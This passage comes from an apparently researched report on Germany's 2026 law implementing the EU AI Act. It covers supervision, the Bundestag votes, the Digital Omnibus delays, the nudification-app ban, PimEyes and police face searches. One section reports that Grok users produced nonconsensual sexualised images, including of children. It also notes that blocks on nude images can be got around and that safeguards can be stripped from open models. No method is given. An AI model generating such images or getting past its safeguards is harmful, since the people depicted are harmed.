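The Greens were also willing to leave supervision with the chamber rather than the data protection authorities. But they wanted the chamber organised like the coordinator for the EU's law on online platforms, an independent body at the same agency, and they wanted the data protection authorities to issue binding guidelines on data protection. The coalition rejected this and left the chamber unchanged. If a court finds that the chamber lacks independence, companies and authorities could challenge its decisions, and Germany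 would have to reorganise supervision in the area where mistakes do the most harm.

### Scattered responsibilities and the charge of bureaucracy

In the March debate, Franziska Brantner of the Greens called the bill a patchwork. She said the sixteen states would each implement it differently, with media authorities in charge in one and data protection commissioners in another, and predicted a repeat of the problems with European data protection law. Bitkom welcomed the law in *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026) because companies would finally know who was responsible, but heise online reported that it also warned that authorities might judge identical systems differently.

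The government replied that the responsibilities of the Federal Network Agency and of supervisors such as BaFin can be clearly separated. This is true of most banks, but it does not address the objection about the states, where sixteen authorities have the same task.

If an authority in one state accepts a system and its neighbour rejects it, the coordination centre can only try to persuade them. The committee's report describes the centre's recommendations for inspections as non-binding, and the exchange in the federal-state committee is non-binding too. The ban on mixed administration, which Roth-Isigkeit had raised in 2024, makes Wildberger's constitutional argument a serious defence of this arrangement. But the argument does not explain why the centre has no power over other federal authorities such as BaFin. That was a political choice, and probably a sensible one if BaFin understands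 banks better than the centre does.

The AfD attacked the law as bureaucracy. Robin Jünger told the Bundestag in March that it would create 43 new federal posts, and that the federal and state governments would spend almost 50 million euros a year on administration and none of it on developers. He wanted Germany to do only the minimum that EU law requires. He also mocked the 30-day rule as a small consolation for companies, and pointed out that the European Commission had not yet set the detailed rules for the sandboxes.

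His figures were roughly right. heise online puts the running costs at 15.9 million euros a year for the federation and 33.1 million for the states. According to the bill printed by the Bundestag, the Federal Network Agency accounts for about 6.2 million. The states account for two-thirds of the spending, a rough indication of how much of the work remains with them.

Jünger's conclusion from them is less convincing. The AI Act requires a market surveillance authority, a single point of contact, a way to complain and access to a sandbox, so even a minimal law would have contained most of the same things. He was also wrong to say that German authorities decide what counts as high-risk. The Act lists the categories, and providers first classify their own systems. In June the AfD complained that the law spread responsibility over six federal and sixteen state authorities. The criticism was fair,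 but the AfD also did not want the obvious remedy, a larger central authority.

Wagner answered Jünger by citing a survey in which 80 per cent of respondents favoured compulsory checks of AI systems by independent bodies. The AI Act relies mostly on self-assessment, so the survey is better evidence for stricter rules than for this law.

AlgorithmWatch and the Greens particularly criticised the lack of a public register of the AI systems that authorities use and of an independent advisory board. Instead of a board, the Digital Committee will discuss the law every six months with representatives of science, business, public administration and civil society. The SPD presented this as continuous involvement. These discussions cost little and keep the subject before members of parliament, but the invited guests have no right to information from the authorities, a right the Greens wanted the board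 to have.

### The votes in June and July

The Bundestag passed the law on 11 June 2026, shortly before 10 p.m. The parties had voted in the Digital Committee the day before:

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee: amendments | CDU/CSU, SPD, Left | AfD | Greens |
| Committee: amended bill | CDU/CSU, SPD | AfD, Greens | Left |
| Committee: coalition's resolution | CDU/CSU, SPD | Left | AfD, Greens |
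| Bundestag: amended bill, as reported by heise online | CDU/CSU, SPD | AfD, Greens, Left | none reported |

If the news report is correct, the Left switched from abstaining to voting against within a day. The Bundestag's official minutes (2026) confirm that the law and the resolution passed, but they do not break the vote down by party. They also contain no speeches on the law, and so no statement by Schätzl.

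The Bundesrat had until 10 July to respond to the law, according to its *Gesetzesbeschluss des Deutschen Bundestages* (2026). It took up the law that day as the first item on its agenda, according to Land Hamburg's *Abstimmverhalten des Landes Hamburg in der 1067. Sitzung des Bundesrates* (2026). The states had reasons to object. The AfD had pointed out in the Digital Committee that the Bundesrat itself had complained of duplicate structures and fragmentation, and that the federation refused to compensate the states for their extra costs.

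The Bundesrat still approved the law, according to Pappelbaum's *KI-Aufsicht in Deutschland* (2026). An attempt to send the law to the mediation committee, where the two chambers renegotiate disputed laws, failed. Mediation would have delayed it beyond 2 August, one year after the deadline Germany had missed.

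## Changes to the AI Act and the first tests of enforcement, to December 2026

The European Commission proposed changes to the AI Act on 19 November 2025, while Germany was still deciding who should enforce it. The changes were part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify several EU digital laws. The amendment to the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the duties for high-risk AI systems would have started to apply.

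### What the EU changed

The Commission wanted to delay the high-risk duties mainly because the technical standards were not ready. The AI Act sets only general requirements, and European standards bodies work out what those requirements mean in practice. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law. Without one, it has to interpret the Act on its own, without knowing whether the supervisor will agree. The Commission also pointed out that many member states had been late in naming their authorities, and Germany was one of them.

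The Commission proposed that the duties begin some months after it confirmed that standards or similar aids were available, and no later than fixed final dates. The European Parliament and the member states dropped the confirmation step and kept only the final dates. Companies can now plan for fixed dates, but the duties will begin even if the standards are late again.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
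|---|---|---|
| Systems used in fields such as hiring, credit scoring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In March 2026, Schätzl described a cancer diagnosis system to the Bundestag to explain why Europe needed the AI Act. But such a system belongs in the second row, and the Act's main requirements will not apply to it until August 2028. EU law on medical devices covers it in the meantime.

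For some systems the delay will last much longer than the table shows. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore start selling a credit-scoring system in autumn 2027 and never have to make it comply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by a later deadline even if their design doesn't change.

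### Schätzl's remark on deregulation

The negotiations in Brussels were still under way when the Bundestag debated the implementing law on 20 March 2026. Schätzl devoted only a few sentences of his speech to them. According to the Bundestag's record, he told the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, that he trusted him to weigh the changes rightly. He offered as a guiding principle that deregulation does not guarantee innovation and that clever regulation does not automatically hinder it.

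The SPD applauded, as did Rebecca Lenhard of the Greens. The record shows no applause from the CDU/CSU at this point, although some of its members clapped at the end of his speech.

Schätzl's call for clever regulation is sensible, but both those who wanted to postpone the high-risk duties and those who wanted to keep the original dates could accept it. Wildberger and Hansjörg Durz of the CSU also called for clever regulation in the same debate, and they wanted considerably more relief for companies than Schätzl asked for. Its practical meaning depends on which rules count as clever, and Schätzl gave no example of a rule he would drop or defend.

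Schätzl did not mention the delay, and it is unclear whether he supports it. His stated trust in Wildberger could mean that he agreed with the government's line in Brussels, or it could have been a polite reminder to the minister that the SPD was watching.

### Where the coalition partners differ

Wildberger told the Bundestag that the government was pressing for improvements to the AI Act and taking an active part in the talks. He said that others would set the standards if Europe tried to regulate away every risk in advance.

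Durz was more direct, saying that the AI Act was not yet friendly enough to innovation, though he agreed that AI needs guardrails and that the EU is the right level for them. He thanked Wildberger for persistent negotiating, which he said had already brought relief for industry and smaller firms, and asked for more. He argued that Germans talk too often about the risks of AI and that the greatest danger is being left behind. His colleague Marvin Schulz of the CDU made similar points.

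Carolin Wagner of the SPD also saw the talks moving in a better direction "in some areas", but her example was a new prohibition. She wanted the EU to ban AI tools that make pornographic images of people without their consent. She cited the actress and presenter Collien Fernandes, because altered pictures and videos of her had circulated for years through fake accounts. Wagner also said that regulation will make innovations fail only if they do not serve people. But a useful product from a small company can also fail because the paperwork costs too much, which was Durz's worry.

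So both partners could support the Digital Omnibus. The CDU/CSU welcomed it because it reduced burdens on companies, and Wagner because it could add protection. Schätzl was closer to Wagner in his doubts about deregulation, but he criticised the companies that want fewer rules less harshly than she did. Neither of them opposed the delay in their speeches, and the SPD shares responsibility for the government that promoted it.

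### The opposition's case against the delay

Sonja Lemke of the Left argued that the government can introduce more high-risk systems at its leisure while the high-risk rules are on hold. She named the police software of the American company Palantir, which some German states already use. The exemption for older systems partly supports her argument, though less for the police than for private companies, because systems for public authorities must eventually comply.

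She exaggerated when she said that the high-risk systems she listed all directly endanger human lives. A faulty border control system can do serious harm without killing anyone. She also attacked plans in the Omnibus to let companies train AI on personal data without consent. Those plans were part of the package's changes to data protection law, which the EU negotiated separately from the AI Act.

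Lenhard accused the government of trying to weaken protection in Brussels because lobbyists for large technology companies wanted it. Franziska Brantner, also of the Greens, called the AI Act a first line of defence but accepted that parts of it might need easing, which she said should be done with garden shears, not a chainsaw. Her position on this was fairly close to Schätzl's. When Brantner said that the AfD wanted to scrap the Act, Robin Jünger of the AfD called out that this was right.

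None of the opposition speakers dealt properly with the missing standards. If the duties had started in August 2026, companies would have had to comply without those standards, and Germany's supervisors would have been in office for only a few weeks. This is a good reason for some delay but a weaker one for sixteen months, and it does not justify permanently exempting systems sold during that time.

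### The ban on nudification apps

Members of the European Parliament had pushed for the ban that Wagner wanted, and it became part of the Omnibus and has applied since 2 December 2026. Nudification apps turn an ordinary photo of a person into a realistic nude image. They had existed for years, but the issue drew the most attention in early 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot built into X, produced many sexualised images of people, including children, without their consent.

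Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that the ban prohibits selling or offering AI systems in the EU that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit acts, without the person's explicit consent. It also covers systems that can generate depictions of child sexual abuse, with very narrow exceptions, for instance for law enforcement.

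The ban also covers general image generators and chatbots that people can use for this purpose, unless they have adequate technical safeguards. OpenAI and Google, for example, block requests to show a person naked, but users can get around these blocks. Supervisors will therefore have to decide how easily a safeguard can fail and still count as adequate.

Open models are harder to deal with, because anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. In *Ergänzung in der KI-Verordnung*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) of AlgorithmWatch welcomed the planned ban, because such images overwhelmingly target women and drive some of them out of public life, but wanted it to be narrow. The group warned that making developers of open models liable for every misuse by others would hurt free research and help the largest companies. The EU took account of this by treating anyone who deliberately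 modifies an open model, for instance by removing its safeguards, as the provider of a new system and liable for it.

In Germany the Federal Network Agency enforces the ban. Two days after it took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still reachable, according to Peters (2026) in *Perversapps*. Two days is too short a time to judge the agency, but the providers had had four months to adapt, so most of these sites probably never intended to comply. Germany also plans to make it a crime to create such images, according to Schwarzwälder Bote's *Regeln für KI-Entwickler* (2026). Authorities could then act against users in Germany even when they can't act against the provider. In March, Wagner had asked the justice minister for tough penalties.

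### The PimEyes case

The EU did not postpone the AI Act's older bans, which have applied since 2 February 2025. One of them became the first public test of the Federal Network Agency as AI supervisor. In October 2026, *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* (Köver, 2026) described how the face search engine PimEyes was operating as before.

A PimEyes user uploads a photo of a face, even a screenshot or a snapshot. PimEyes measures features such as the distances between eyes, nose and mouth, and compares them with those of billions of faces it has found online. Within seconds it shows similar faces with links to the pages where they appear. Those pages often lead to a name, an employer or a home town, so a stalker could identify a stranger from one picture taken on the street. A subscription costs 32.90 euros a month and allows 75 searches a day.

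The AI Act bans building face databases by indiscriminate scraping, a description that closely fits the search engine PimEyes. Köver thinks PimEyes very likely uses the banned technology, and a Bundestag paper treats the search engine as already illegal.

For almost a year and a half nobody in Germany could enforce the ban, because the government had not named a supervisor. The Federal Network Agency took over in summer 2026. By October it had received one complaint about PimEyes, though it can investigate without one. It could demand information and documents from the company and clarify whether the ban applies. When asked what it was doing, the agency said it does not comment on planned or current proceedings. It may already have been investigating, so the article's title, which says that nobody enforces the ban, may be too strong.

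An older case suggests the difficulties the agency faces. Someone complained about the search engine PimEyes to Hamburg's data protection authority in July 2020. The authority considers PimEyes illegal but took no effective action because the company seems to be based in Dubai, according to *No action taken against PimEyes* by noyb, an Austrian data protection group. The group sued the authority over this in April 2026, and the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, supports the suit. In *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance*, kantorkel (2026) wrote for the club that the authority had done nothing for five years and then simply dropped the case.

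The AI Act allows fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaking one of its bans. Such fines are a serious threat to companies with offices in Europe, but much less so to companies without them.

The index page *Schlagwort* lists Köver's article as tagged with Schätzl's name, but the tag does not show what he thinks of the PimEyes case. The case can more easily be judged by the standard he set in March, that supervision has to work in practice. Germany now has an authority responsible for the case, but by October 2026 there was no visible result.

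### Face searches by the police

The government itself wants to let the police use face searches to compare photos of suspects with images on the internet. Justice minister Stefanie Hubig, of the SPD, defends the plan. According to Biometric Update's *German govt retries pitch to let police use facial recognition*, the government says that its change to the code of criminal procedure would involve neither a permanent database nor live surveillance through public webcams. More than a dozen civil society groups fear that authorities could hire companies such as PimEyes.

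The dispute is partly technical. To compare one face with the faces on the internet, a computer normally has to collect and measure those faces first, which comes close to what the AI Act forbids. The ban applies to the police as well as to companies, according to a statement published by the Bundestag. In a motion, the Left party cites a January 2026 opinion in which parliament's research services largely confirm the technical objection but describe some scenarios in which a database might be lawful.

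In the March debate the SPD appeared to be the coalition partner more concerned with protection, but Hubig, an SPD minister, is defending a plan for police searches that may conflict with one of the AI Act's bans.

### The September debate and the most capable models

On 25 September 2026 the Bundestag debated AI regulation again, this time in an Aktuelle Stunde requested by the Greens. An Aktuelle Stunde is a debate of short speeches on a topical subject that ends without a vote on a motion. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026) reports that speakers from several parties thanked the Greens for putting the subject on the agenda. The debate was about whether German developers have enough freedom and whether the state is keeping its promise to protect people. It is unclear whether Schätzl spoke, so none of the positions taken there can be attributed to him.

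Schätzl came closest to discussing the risks of the most capable AI models in his speeches of March and April 2026. In March he warned that AI concentrates power in a few hands, and in April that only a few actors might control models able to find security weaknesses in almost any system. He did not discuss the risk that people might no longer be able to direct or stop an AI system, and he took no position on whether companies should develop the most capable models more slowly.

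His work on the implementing law gave him little occasion to do so, because the Commission's AI Office, not the German authorities, supervises general-purpose models. But in his April speech on computing power, he asked for hundreds of billions of euros so that Europe could compete. He attached no conditions to that money, though someone who wanted slower development probably would have.
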